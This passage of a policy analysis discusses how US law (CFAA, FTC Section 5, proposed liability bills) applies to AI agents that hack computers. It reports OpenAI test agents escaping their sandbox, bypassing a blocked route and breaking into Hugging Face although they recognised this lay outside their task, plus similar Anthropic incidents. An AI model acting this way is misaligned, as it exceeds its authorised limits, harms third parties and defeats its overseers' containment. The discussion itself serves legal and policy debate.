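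Telephone companies also have to report large outages, whatever the cause, to the Federal Communications Commission. One common threshold is 900,000 "user-minutes", the number of affected users multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. A 24-hour outage like Microsoft's would reach that threshold if it affected 625 users throughout. Microsoft's outage affected far more people, but the rule covers telephone and similar networks, not office email.

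There is a good case for extending such a duty to the largest email and cloud services. Microsoft chose to publish a detailed explanation that other companies can learn from, but Apple gave no cause. Unless both kinds of company report, nobody can check whether hurried patches for AI-discovered flaws are causing more outages. The threshold for reporting would need to be high, or most reports would describe brief faults that interest nobody outside the company.

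### Is existing law enough?

Speakers at the 2 December hearing disagreed over whether such gaps call for new laws. Eric Burlison pointed to the laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access, and wanted to know "where our existing laws are inadequate" before Congress wrote more. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) explains that prosecutors have several laws to choose from. The main one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In June, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise enforcing it against people who use AI to break into computers.

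The CFAA works well when a person uses AI as a tool. Whoever broke into the intelligence agencies' system, apparently with Artex, might be hard to find or arrest, but prosecutors would have no trouble explaining the crime.

Computer crime law is hard to apply when nobody asked for a break-in, because the basic offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The employees who started OpenAI's test intended the agents to attack practice programs in a sandbox. The agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, but an AI agent cannot be a defendant, and no settled rule treats its reasoning as the company's intent. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that the same act would be a crime if a person had knowingly done it.

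Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think prosecutors could get around this. They point to a clause covering anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it turns off safeguards and leaves a skilled hacking model with a path to the internet.

The wording of the clause makes this difficult because recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional, which it wasn't here. Both precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite involved intentional access. Porsche deliberately sent a software update to customers' cars, and Robert Morris deliberately released a program that spread across computer networks. They meant to reach other people's computers, even if they did not mean to cause the harm that followed, whereas OpenAI was trying, however poorly, to keep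 its agents contained.

A prosecutor would probably rely most on OpenAI's decision to restart the test after the earlier escapes. That is good evidence of recklessness, but weaker evidence that anyone intended the agents to enter Hugging Face, especially since staff had blocked the route they knew about. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

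Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they face the same problem because they have to show a violation. The act also rules out claims over the negligent design of software. A negligence suit under state law looks more promising, because the victim would only have to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* quotes legal experts who expect most cases to be negligence suits, and notes that each new incident makes it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable.

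### Senator Hawley's proposal

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued for changing the CFAA to make developers criminally liable when their agents hack. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have since introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

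This would close the gap, because a developer could face charges even if nobody at the company had intended the break-in. The company's managers would also have a strong personal reason to check that a sandbox was sealed.

But serious offences rarely carry criminal punishment without intent, and with good reason, since an engineer can take every sensible precaution and still miss a flaw that even the software's maker does not know about. If the law covered operators as well as developers, it should not bring the same charge against a small business that buys an agent to manage its invoices as against the company that trained the model, because the business cannot inspect that training. A narrower change would apply the recklessness standard to the access as well as the damage, so that a company would break the law if it ignored a known and serious risk that its agents would get out.

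Harsh liability could also reduce reporting. Anthropic found its three incidents by choosing to reread its old test runs. A company that expected prosecution might not look, or might ask its lawyers before telling a victim. CIRCIA partly addresses this by keeping a report out of evidence. An AI liability law could do the same, or reduce the penalty for a company that promptly warns the people its agents have harmed.

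### The FTC's powers or binding duties

Neil Chilson preferred to start with the Federal Trade Commission. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the agency has long used it against companies with poor data security. Chilson told the members that the law can require people who run AI tests to use "reasonable care" and hold them responsible if they do not. Unlike a CFAA case, an FTC case does not require proof that anyone intended a break-in.

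Section 5 also has limits. It protects consumers, so the FTC would have to show how a break-in at another company had injured them or how the developer had misled them. The agency can normally seek a fine only when a company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule. The most important limit for reporting is that Section 5 does not require a developer to tell the FTC about an incident, so the agency may not learn of one it could investigate.

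White reports that Chilson would accept a stronger measure, a "clearly defined duty" to reduce grave risks from frontier AI, if regulators found that current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm. That brings Chilson closer to Morgan Plummer than their opening positions suggest, though Plummer would not wait for the finding.

Plummer wanted Congress to make developers test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents to federal regulators and give independent evaluators access, according to Johnson. Maxwell Frost similarly demanded that companies secure the systems they operate. The reporting duty is the best answer to Burlison's question, because the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases show that existing law does not require such reports. It is less clear that a testing duty would help, because OpenAI's agents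 escaped during such a test, and most of them ran on a model that the company had not released. A testing rule also needs to cover how companies run the tests.

The SAFE AI Act's draft text would partly do this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal use and release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that closely fits the Hugging Face case. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations to do the checking. These organisations may be easier to staff than a new government team, but their evaluators need protection from the companies whose work they criticise, and Plummer also asked for such protection.

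Burlison also worried that a regulation can take two or three years to write, by which time the technology will have changed. The worry is reasonable, since CIRCIA has taken more than four and a half years and is still not in force. However, the long argument has been over who must report and how to avoid duplication, and the 72-hour limit makes as much sense now as it did in 2022. Hashim and colleagues criticise the SAFE AI Act for a similar delay, since most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The Act's power to halt a dangerous model would begin almost immediately. Congress could make a duty to warn victims begin as soon, because a company does not need a new safety standard to tell somebody that its agent has broken in.
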